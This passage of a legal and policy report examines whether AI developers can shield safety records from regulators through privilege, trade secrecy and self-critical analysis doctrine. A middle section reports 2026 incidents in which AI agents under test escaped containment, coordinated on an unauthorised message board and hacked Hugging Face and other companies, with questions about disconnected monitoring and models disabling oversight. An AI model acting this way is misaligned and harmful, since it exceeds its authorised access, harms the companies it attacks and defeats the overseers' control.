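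But the judge ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. District law extends the exception to other misconduct that undermines the court process. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability while related litigation was under way. She did not find that Meta had done so, and noted that this question was not before her. A Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

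Two courts in California looked at the same documents and refused to apply the exception. Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026) explains that the federal judge accepted that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose its protection. But the judge upheld the privilege because earlier versions of the study and slides still existed and could be compared with the later ones. The judge ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and warned that the ruling would lose its basis if they turned out not to exist. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) notes that state attorneys general were among those seeking access to the lawyers' advice.

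The state court in Los Angeles went further in protecting advice about future work, holding that a lawyer's advice on the direction of research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it is privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The ruling appears in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed to support Meta's challenge to the District's ruling. The groups argued that nearly all advice about reducing legal risk makes a future case harder to prove, so an exception for "obfuscating" liability could apply to most of what company lawyers do.

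That is a serious objection to the judge's wording, although the advice in the messages was more specific than most. The District's highest court let the orders stand in July 2026 but did not fully endorse them. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges said they would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud.

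A simpler argument against the privilege is that it does not cover business advice, even when a lawyer gives it. In August 2026, four states' claims against Meta were on trial in federal court, and a former researcher was expected to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice. She planned to examine each communication separately, and protected one that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. Even where a lawyer's instruction was privileged, she said, the witness could describe what the original report contained.

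This approach does not require an investigator to show that anyone committed fraud, so it may be more useful against AI developers than the crime-fraud exception. However, other judges need not follow it, and Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that California's state courts apply a different standard.

Suppose the invented developer's lawyer read a draft of the post-incident review and told the engineers to delete a sentence about the tester's warning. The District's approach might give a regulator the lawyer's message if litigation was already under way. The federal approach in California would probably give the regulator both versions of the review, which would reveal the warning but not necessarily why the engineers deleted the sentence.

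An independent reviewer may also have to check whether a claim of privilege is genuine. Law360 reported that in September 2026, lawyers for people suing Meta asked for a court-appointed official, called a special master, to review the company's privilege claims. Regulators face the same difficulty when a developer lists dozens of safety records as legal advice.

### In-house lawyers and self-incrimination in the EU

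EU competition law gives companies less protection for advice from their own lawyers than for advice from outside lawyers. *Akzo Nobel* (2010) arose after the European Commission searched the British offices of a chemicals group and copied two emails between a manager and a lawyer employed by the group. The EU's Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged in a Commission competition investigation. The Court reasoned that a lawyer who depends on an employer for a salary cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer, even if professional rules require independence.

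An earlier case, *AM&S* (1982), protects a client's communications with a lawyer only if they are made for the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent and qualified to practise in a member state. This would exclude an American developer's general counsel in San Francisco and probably an outside lawyer qualified only in New York. The red-team memo could then be privileged against the Federal Trade Commission but not against European officials.

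*Orkem* (1989) gives companies a narrow right against self-incrimination. The Commission was investigating a suspected cartel among makers of thermoplastics and sent Orkem, a French chemicals company, a list of questions. The Court held that the company had to answer questions about facts and produce existing documents, even if they helped prove an infringement. But the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting one, because the Commission had to prove the infringement itself. American companies have no equivalent right, because the constitutional protection against self-incrimination applies only to individuals.

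Neither judgment concerned the AI Act, which has no article setting out a rule on legal privilege or self-incrimination. No EU court appears to have decided how either rule applies to the Act. The Commission can request documents under the Act, and Madden, of IBM, treats privilege as a possible exception in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*.

A similar approach is likely under the AI Act because the Court derived both protections from general principles of EU law, not from a specific clause in the competition rules. The Act's silence therefore probably does not exclude them. The argument that employed lawyers lack independence also does not depend on anything specific to cartels. If the courts extend both judgments, the AI Office could demand the safety committee's minutes and ask who opposed the release, but it could not require the developer to state that the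 release broke the law.

### Safety findings as trade secrets

Under California law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. This definition covers far more than a model's source code or the numerical weights it learns in training. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the examples of research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

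Safety findings can qualify as trade secrets on the same basis. A developer might invent a fast test for dangerous abilities that a rival could copy from the basic idea, or a rival might learn from the raw logs how the model solves difficult problems. The claim is weaker for a finding that a safeguard failed. The law protects information that is valuable because it is kept from people who could profit by using it, and the risk of embarrassment or lost customers is not enough. The developer can still refuse on security grounds to publish the prompt that defeated the safeguard.

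SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under the Act when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, so it should still be on file if an attorney general later subpoenas it.

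Developers do not need anyone's approval for their redactions. Hattingh, writing about the state bills shortly before SB 53 became law, warned that developers could redact information essential to understanding a risk and still comply. He also expected them to use doubtful trade-secret claims to hide information for other reasons, because the definition is so broad that companies can nearly always argue that it applies. He proposed barring trade-secret redactions that leave the public without reasonable information about catastrophic risks, and giving officials a formal procedure for contesting redactions. The final version of SB 53 included neither proposal. The attorney general could presumably sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first need a reason to suspect that it was unnecessary.

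The constitutional protection for trade secrets mainly matters when a government publishes them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose companies' data on the safety of pesticides. It held that disclosure could amount to taking Monsanto's property if the government had promised secrecy when it received the data. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law made no such promise. Hattingh recounts that a federal appeals court later protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though the government had not explicitly promised secrecy. He fears that AI laws that always defer to trade secrecy will encourage developers to expect the same treatment.

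Monsanto had already given its data to the agency, and the dispute was about what the agency could do with it. A trade secret keeps its value as long as competitors do not learn it, and an official who reads the record under a duty of confidentiality is not a competitor. American and European laws reflect this difference:

- The Federal Trade Commission may not publish trade secrets it obtains, and federal employees who disclose them without authority can face criminal charges.
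- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) protects employees who disclose a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law.
- The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) leaves in place laws that require companies to give secrets to public authorities.

California's Evidence Code recognises a privilege for trade secrets, except where it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A developer could invoke the privilege against a state subpoena. A court could respond by restricting who may read the record, which would address the competitive harm while still giving the investigator the evidence.

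The remaining risk of leaks and break-ins is a reason to limit copying or to have officials read the most sensitive logs at the developer's office, just as Illinois lets developers require their auditors to read such material on site. The risk would justify refusing access outright only if no arrangement could make access reasonably safe.

### Records that nobody writes

A developer can avoid every dispute about privilege by not creating records. Its committee can meet without taking minutes, its testers can phone the lawyer instead of writing, and it can skip tests that might produce unwelcome results.

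Lawyers openly advise companies to be careful about what employees write. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice present such advice as ordinary legal work, citing a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* and a manual that suggests telling employees to stop writing memos about a dispute. Some of the advice is sensible, because an engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be using a legal term loosely. But a tester who has learned to avoid alarming language may describe a serious flaw too mildly for anyone to act on it.

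Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that AI developers may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort information about risks. They identify several methods, including influencing which research is done and not acknowledging a risk. Their evidence comes from historical patterns in industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Those parallels make the concern plausible but do not establish how often frontier developers avoid creating safety records. That would be hard to measure, because there is little evidence of a test that nobody ran.

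Privilege can make this kind of avoidance harder to detect. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a lawyer could confidentially advise a developer not to pursue a line of research, as long as nobody destroyed or concealed evidence. The federal court's solution in the Meta dispute depended on comparing documents from before and after the lawyers' advice. If the advice came before anyone had started work, there would be no earlier documents to compare.

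Deleting a record that already exists carries much more legal risk. Once a company reasonably expects litigation, it must preserve relevant evidence. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to do so in an antitrust case by letting employees use internal chats that disappeared after 24 hours. A company may also design a system so that the company never holds readable records. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the service provider from reading users' messages, can spare a company from answering government subpoenas for them. They do not dispute that encryption can also protect users' privacy.

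The EU's Code of Practice and developers' own published frameworks require some record of key decisions, but a developer could satisfy many of these duties with a short account of the majority's reasons.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that might help, including requiring companies to run experiments, limiting confidentiality and expanding legal privileges. Limiting confidentiality would expose more existing records, while expanding privileges might encourage companies to create records they otherwise wouldn't. Which effect is larger depends on how much fear of disclosure changes what employees write.

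### How the grounds apply to the launch file

The table assumes that a US regulator has issued a valid demand and that the developer's ordinary staff carried out the tests.

| Record | Privilege or work product | Trade secrecy | Could the developer avoid creating it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | Very unlikely | Strong against publishing test methods, weak against a regulator | Only by skipping the tests or not logging them |
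| Evaluation report | Unlikely, even if a lawyer reviewed it | Strong against publishing some methods and results, weak against a regulator | Difficult if the developer must report results |
| Red-team memo | Likely for the request for legal advice, possibly for the whole memo | Doubtful for the flaw, though security may justify not publishing the prompt | Yes, by speaking to the lawyer instead |
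| Safety committee minutes | Only for passages recording legal advice | Possible for technical details or product plans, weak against a regulator | Partly, by recording the outcome without the dissent |
| Executive's decision note | Only for passages recording legal advice | Possible for product plans, weak against a regulator | Difficult if the developer's framework requires a record |
| Post-incident review | Unlikely if the engineers needed it anyway | Possible for technical details, weak against a regulator | Often, unless the law or the developer's framework requires one |

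The red-team memo has the best claim to protection, because in it the tester asked a lawyer a legal question. If the tester also sent it to the engineers as a bug report, a court might decide that its main purpose was technical. The developer could avoid that problem by having the tester write separate documents for the engineers and the lawyer. The regulator would then get the description of the flaw, and the tester could still ask the lawyer candidly about the company's possible liability.

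The minutes are much harder to withhold. If a lawyer attended the meeting, privilege would protect any legal advice the lawyer gave, but not the other members' views on whether the model was ready. The fifth member's case for delay is a judgement about safety, and a trade-secret claim would not normally keep it from an attorney general who could read it in confidence. To withhold that argument, the developer would need a privilege for the deliberations themselves, which SB 53 does not provide.

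## Requests for developers' records in 2026 and how they were answered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic soon reported three incidents in which its own models hacked other companies. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Officials therefore asked mostly about how OpenAI tests and contains its models, and less about any decision to release one.

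State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI before the attack. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that by June a group of them had requested information on many topics, and that the company said it was cooperating.

The requests after July had very different legal force. A developer can decline a request made in a letter from a member of Congress, but it must comply with a valid subpoena. It can negotiate terms with an outside evaluator.

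### Letters from members of Congress

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They demanded the logs of the incident and asked more than 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). The questions included whether anyone had warned the company beforehand and when it could have stopped the attack.

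The letter could not compel an answer. House committees can issue subpoenas but individual members cannot, and the Democrats, as the minority party, did not control the committees.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that the company described its work on automatically shutting down misbehaving AI systems but declined to hand over the logs. OpenAI also referred the members to already public material, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post and a report by outside evaluators.

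In his response on 2 September, Casar (2026) called this insufficient and listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as some reports claimed;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had done so and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test;
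- what instructions and scoring incentives the models had received.

To answer the question about classification, OpenAI would have had to reveal part of its internal decision-making. The answer could also have shown whether the company followed its own rules.

Casar does not mention any reason OpenAI gave for withholding the logs. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, which suggests he wanted the logs published. OpenAI could fairly have objected to publication on security grounds, but that objection would have been much weaker against showing a committee the logs in confidence or giving it a count of incidents.

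Casar and 21 colleagues sent a similar letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August, also without providing the logs. In his response, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often the models it used internally had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and had not fully explained which models and dates were covered by the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. Again, he mentions no reason for the refusal.

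Anthropic had also assured the members that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. Casar answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. An outsider does need more than a summary to check it, but Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so METR might be able to check the claim without the logs becoming public.

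Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. He and other House Democrats also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to work with committees on hearings about the incidents, according to Casar's office. A committee that took up the matter could issue subpoenas if the companies still refused.

### Alabama's request for the names of concerned employees

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general sent Altman a letter demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told OpenAI to stop a narrow group of hacking evaluations until it could show it could run them responsibly. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety* reports that Alabama later issued a subpoena in which six of the 16 requests reused the letter's wording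 almost unchanged.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's power to investigate deceptive trade practices. It orders OpenAI to produce all documents about the July attack and the testing that led to it, including those about safety measures. It also requires documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer system.

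Some of the requests are extremely broad. One is for all materials relating to the unreleased model, which could include its design, its training data and nearly every message that engineers wrote about it. OpenAI could reasonably object that much of this has nothing to do with whether it deceived consumers, but it would have a far weaker case for withholding the logs of the attack itself.

As in an FTC investigation, OpenAI must list and justify any document it withholds as privileged. If only part of a document is privileged, OpenAI must hand over the rest. It must also produce earlier drafts, which would let investigators see whether anyone softened a warning. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it and why.

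Alabama also wants OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce all documents about those concerns. The request has no start date and is not limited to the July attack. If the dissenting committee member in the invented case had objected to how the company tested its model, a request like Alabama's would cover both the objection and the member's name.

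People who raised concerns may know whether managers ignored a warning, so investigators have good reason to look for them. But OpenAI would have to compile the list of names, so its managers would learn who had complained, including people who had told only a colleague. The Next Web points out that the 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. Alabama could have reduced the risk of retaliation by asking for the documents first and requesting names only where it needed a witness.

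No answer from OpenAI to the Alabama subpoena appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the company complied, objected or negotiated a narrower request.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The announcement does not list the records Bonta wanted or name the statute he used. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

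About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. The complaint refers to more than one subpoena. According to the state, OpenAI had responded with only:

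- a small amount of publicly available information;
- blog posts, which the state calls "self-serving";
- redacted copies of a few dozen communications with people outside the company, which described some of the incidents in general terms.

If this account is accurate, California had received no internal safety records, such as test logs, internal reviews or minutes. It had received only what OpenAI had already told other people, with parts removed.

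The state alleges this refusal in the complaint's introduction but does not mention a legal ground for it there. Attorney-client privilege is unlikely to explain most of the redactions, because OpenAI had already sent these messages to outsiders. Trade secrecy, security or the privacy of the organisations affected would be more plausible grounds, though fairly weak ones against an attorney general.

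OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. He also argued that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes much the same statement.

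The two accounts are partly compatible. The state says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the company had shared at least one important fact. But Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents. Pusateri's statement does not directly address that complaint or explain the redactions. Even when a company publishes a report, an investigator needs the underlying records to find out whether it is complete.

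Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company itself had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state cannot tell without details of each case, which is a good argument for its request.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, emphasises the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The lawsuit makes two broader legal claims, that OpenAI engaged in unfair or deceptive business practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. California wants court orders to change the company's conduct, the return of profits gained through any misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. By late November no court had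 ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit gives California another way to obtain the records. As a plaintiff, it can use discovery, in which each side demands evidence from the other. The judge could order OpenAI to produce documents.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than it gave Congress or, according to the state, California. On 29 July it agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

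The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. On the first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied a much fuller set on the last visit.

They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning that models write out as they work). They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. These records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

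OpenAI also let the investigators question nine of its researchers in some depth. The investigators could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved in the attack. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis, and the investigators valued that use at roughly $400,000.

The agreement covered only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list several subjects that they did not investigate:

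- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate;
- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern;
- agents' use of message boards during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates make sense for a study of how the agents carried out the attack, but the period between them leaves out much of what a regulator would need to judge the company.

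Casar wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times. Both dates fall within the agreed period, but the investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so they could not determine who had seen the alerts and decided to continue the evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes similar criticism of the reports, including that they did not explain why OpenAI kept the evaluation running after discovering the message board.

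METR and Redwood had extensive access to the raw test logs but little access to records of what managers knew and decided.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

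The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information not already public. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version of the report contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They stated at the front of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions.

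This statement gives readers a useful check, because an evaluator who objected to an important deletion could at least reveal that something had been deleted, but only if the evaluator was willing to do so. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and call the investigation an excellent precedent. There is no evidence that OpenAI made them suppress a finding. But a regulator with subpoena power does not need to be invited back, so it has less reason to make such compromises.

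OpenAI showed more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to people outside the company, so it evidently did not consider them too sensitive for any outsider to read. This weakens one possible argument for keeping logs from regulators. But OpenAI chose the readers, set their questions and controlled what they could publish. An attorney general would not accept those conditions and could use the same logs to sue.

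### The dispute over evaluators' right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

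Reuters attributes the account to two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One source said the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators placed at one developer from working at another at the same time.

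By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently changed. The company told Reuters that the claim about editorial control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship.

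OpenAI's standard practice was to redact confidential information from reports, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text.

Anthropic's answer largely confirms the report for new evaluators, since a right to approve an evaluator's report is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's position formally leaves evaluators more freedom, but much depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Another source, familiar with past dealings with the companies, said that valuable intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments over redactions.

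An evaluator might find that a model can disable its own monitoring. The model's method might reveal how the developer built the monitoring system, which could be a legitimate secret, but the public needs to know that the model succeeded. A contract that lets the developer remove the method but not the result would protect both interests, whereas a general right to remove confidential information might let the developer remove the result too.

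More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for stronger terms, including independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Developers choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement, so an evaluator may soften its language even if its contract gives it complete freedom. In November, Apollo Research accepted terms from OpenAI that bar redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms address the contractual problem, but not the evaluator's dependence on the developer.

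### How the refusals differ

Developers withheld information in four main ways:

| Type of refusal | Example | What the developer withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a voluntary request | House Democrats' letters to OpenAI and Anthropic | Logs and answers to several questions | None that Casar mentions |
| Answering a legal demand only in part, as the state alleges | California's subpoenas to OpenAI | Detailed information about all known incidents | None in the complaint's introduction or OpenAI's public statement |
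| Limiting what evaluators investigate | METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI | Assessment of its safeguards, of its own investigation, and of earlier and later incidents | Reasons for the start and end dates only |
| Limiting what evaluators publish | METR and Redwood's report | Most direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some figures | Intellectual property |

Only California's dispute directly tests whether a developer can keep safety records from a regulator. The House members had no power to compel an answer, and the evaluators had accepted limits in exchange for access. Intellectual property was the only clearly stated reason for withholding information, and it concerned publication, not access by officials.

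Neither company appears to have argued publicly that handing over these records would make its staff less candid, or that a developer needs autonomy from regulators to do its safety work. OpenAI may still make either argument in California if the state demands the same records through discovery.

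## The claim that outside access makes internal safety reviews less candid

Organisations that want to keep internal reviews private often argue that people are less frank when they expect an outsider to read what they write. The full argument has five steps:

1. A reviewer expects that someone outside the organisation may read the review.
2. The reviewer fears what the reader could do to the reviewer, a colleague or the organisation.
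3. The reviewer therefore writes less, or describes problems more mildly.
4. As a result, the organisation notices fewer hazards.
5. It then fixes fewer of them.

In the invented case, if the fifth committee member had expected an attorney general to read the minutes, she might have kept quiet about wanting a delay, or the committee might have recorded only that it approved the release.

The fourth step may not follow from the third. If she argued aloud for delay and the minutes left it out, the other four members would still have heard the warning. Written candour matters more when the people who could fix the flaw were not in the room, or when someone needs the record months later. To justify immunity from a regulator, the argument also needs the premise that fear of disclosure hides a greater number of fixable hazards than the regulator would get fixed by reading the records.

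### The hospital case that made the argument law

The self-critical analysis privilege originated in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a decision of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Frank Bredice died in December 1966. The plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had examined his death, and the judge refused.

The body that accredited American hospitals required these meetings. At least once a month, staff had to review selected deaths, infections, complications and errors in diagnosis, purely to improve care. The doctors understood that their discussions would stay confidential. The judge reasoned that they would not criticise each other constructively if a suggestion could be used as an accusation in court. He created a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could overcome only by showing extraordinary circumstances.

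He had little evidence about how doctors behave. His opinion mentions one doctor's testimony and the accreditation standards. He also predicted that disclosure would end the meetings, which seems inconsistent with his own account, because a hospital that stopped holding them would have risked its accreditation. A more plausible prediction would have been that the meetings would continue and doctors would say less in them.

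The judge stressed that the committees reviewed completed treatment and played no part in patients' current care. He added that later opinions of the treatment were not relevant to the lawsuit. The invented developer's post-incident review fits this description fairly well. The developer's safety committee does not, because it was deciding whether to release the model, and an investigator would want to know what its members thought at the time.

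### Why a ship's safety committee lost the same argument

The Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992) involved a safety committee much more like an AI developer's. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, slipped on deck in December 1988 and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking roller chock, a device that stops mooring lines from rubbing against the hull. He asked for about a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee.

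The company gave him heavily redacted extracts from four meetings, which mentioned the leak, and claimed privilege for the rest. A magistrate accepted the claim. The ship's captain and chief mate then relied on the magistrate's order when they refused to say who had known what about the leak. The trial judge also upheld the privilege, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

The appeals court ordered a new trial. It noted that other courts generally required an organisation to meet three conditions, and it added a fourth:

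- the information comes from the organisation's own critical self-analysis;
- the public has a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information;
- disclosure in lawsuits would reduce the flow;
- the organisation expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it confidential.

Without deciding whether the privilege exists, the court held that it could not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. Its main reason was that disclosure would rarely stop companies from conducting these reviews, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. The judges pointed out that carmakers kept running safety reviews after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. They also doubted that the minutes were meant to be secret, since they saw no point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then hiding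 it.

These judges had no more data than the judge in *Bredice*. Their reasoning also explains why a company would hold a review, but not how frankly people speak in it. A junior officer on a cruise line's safety committee may have good reason not to contradict the captain in writing, even if the company has strong reasons to run the committee.

The court did accept that candour might suffer in an investigation after an accident, and it did not disagree with an earlier ruling that protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. But it thought it perverse to assume that fear of a lawsuit would inhibit a review whose purpose is to prevent lawsuits. That reasoning is persuasive if the company fixes what its reviewers find. If managers overrule a warning, as those at the invented developer did, the minutes become evidence against them, and they may prefer that the next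 warning not be written down.

A frontier developer would have mixed success in meeting the four conditions. It could show more easily than a cruise line that it keeps its safety minutes confidential, partly because some details would help attackers. But it would struggle to show that disclosure would stop its reviews, because state laws and its own published framework require it to assess risks anyway.

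Those laws also give developers a fairness argument that was unavailable in *Dowling*. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that it may be unfair to make a company give an opposing litigant a damning assessment that the government required it to write. The argument would help a developer against the company whose network the customer broke into, but much less against the government that required the assessment.

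Federal trial courts still often use the four conditions, as a federal court in Massachusetts observed in 2018, and some companies meet them. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a ruling that protected American Airlines' internal safety reports. The plaintiffs wanted the reports to rebut safety arguments the airline might use to defend its employment practices. These plaintiffs were private litigants, like Bredice's representatives and Dowling.

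### The argument against a federal agency

In *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980), the D.C. Circuit considered a company's use of this argument against a regulator. TRW was a credit reporting agency that sold lenders information about credit applicants. The FTC began informally investigating the company in 1971 after consumers complained. TRW then sent auditors to its branch offices to check whether the branches were obeying credit reporting law. The auditors listed problems and suggested solutions, and branch managers replied in writing with any corrective action they planned.

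In 1976 the FTC issued a subpoena. TRW produced more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 of the audit reports and replies, on the ground that disclosure would discourage confidential self-criticism. The court ordered the company to hand them over, for two separate reasons:

- The privilege exists to serve the public interest, and the public also has a strong interest in quick and effective investigations. Courts had refused the privilege against government agencies "with apparent uniformity".
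- Congress had given the FTC broad power to demand documents, and judges should not second-guess that choice.

The court decided that any loss of candour among TRW's auditors could not defeat a valid FTC subpoena. It did not decide whether the auditors would be less frank if they expected the FTC to read their reports.

By the autumn of 1972, TRW was convinced that the FTC was about to file a complaint, and it started the audits in response. One company's behaviour proves little, and TRW may have hoped to keep the results private, but any estimate of how many reviews regulators discourage should also include the reviews they prompt.

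A state-created privilege would not exempt a developer from the *TRW* rule, at least in an FTC investigation. The FTC (1994) has ruled, citing *TRW*, that federal law determines which privileges apply when a federal agency investigates possible violations of federal law. But a state legislature could create a privilege that binds the state's own investigators, including its attorney general, in investigations under state law. California's legislature has not created a general privilege for self-critical reviews. The state's Evidence Code does not let judges create new privileges, and a state appeals court refused to recognise this one in 1996.

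### How much candour a shield would have to save

A simple calculation shows how much candour must be lost before secrecy leads to more fixes. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

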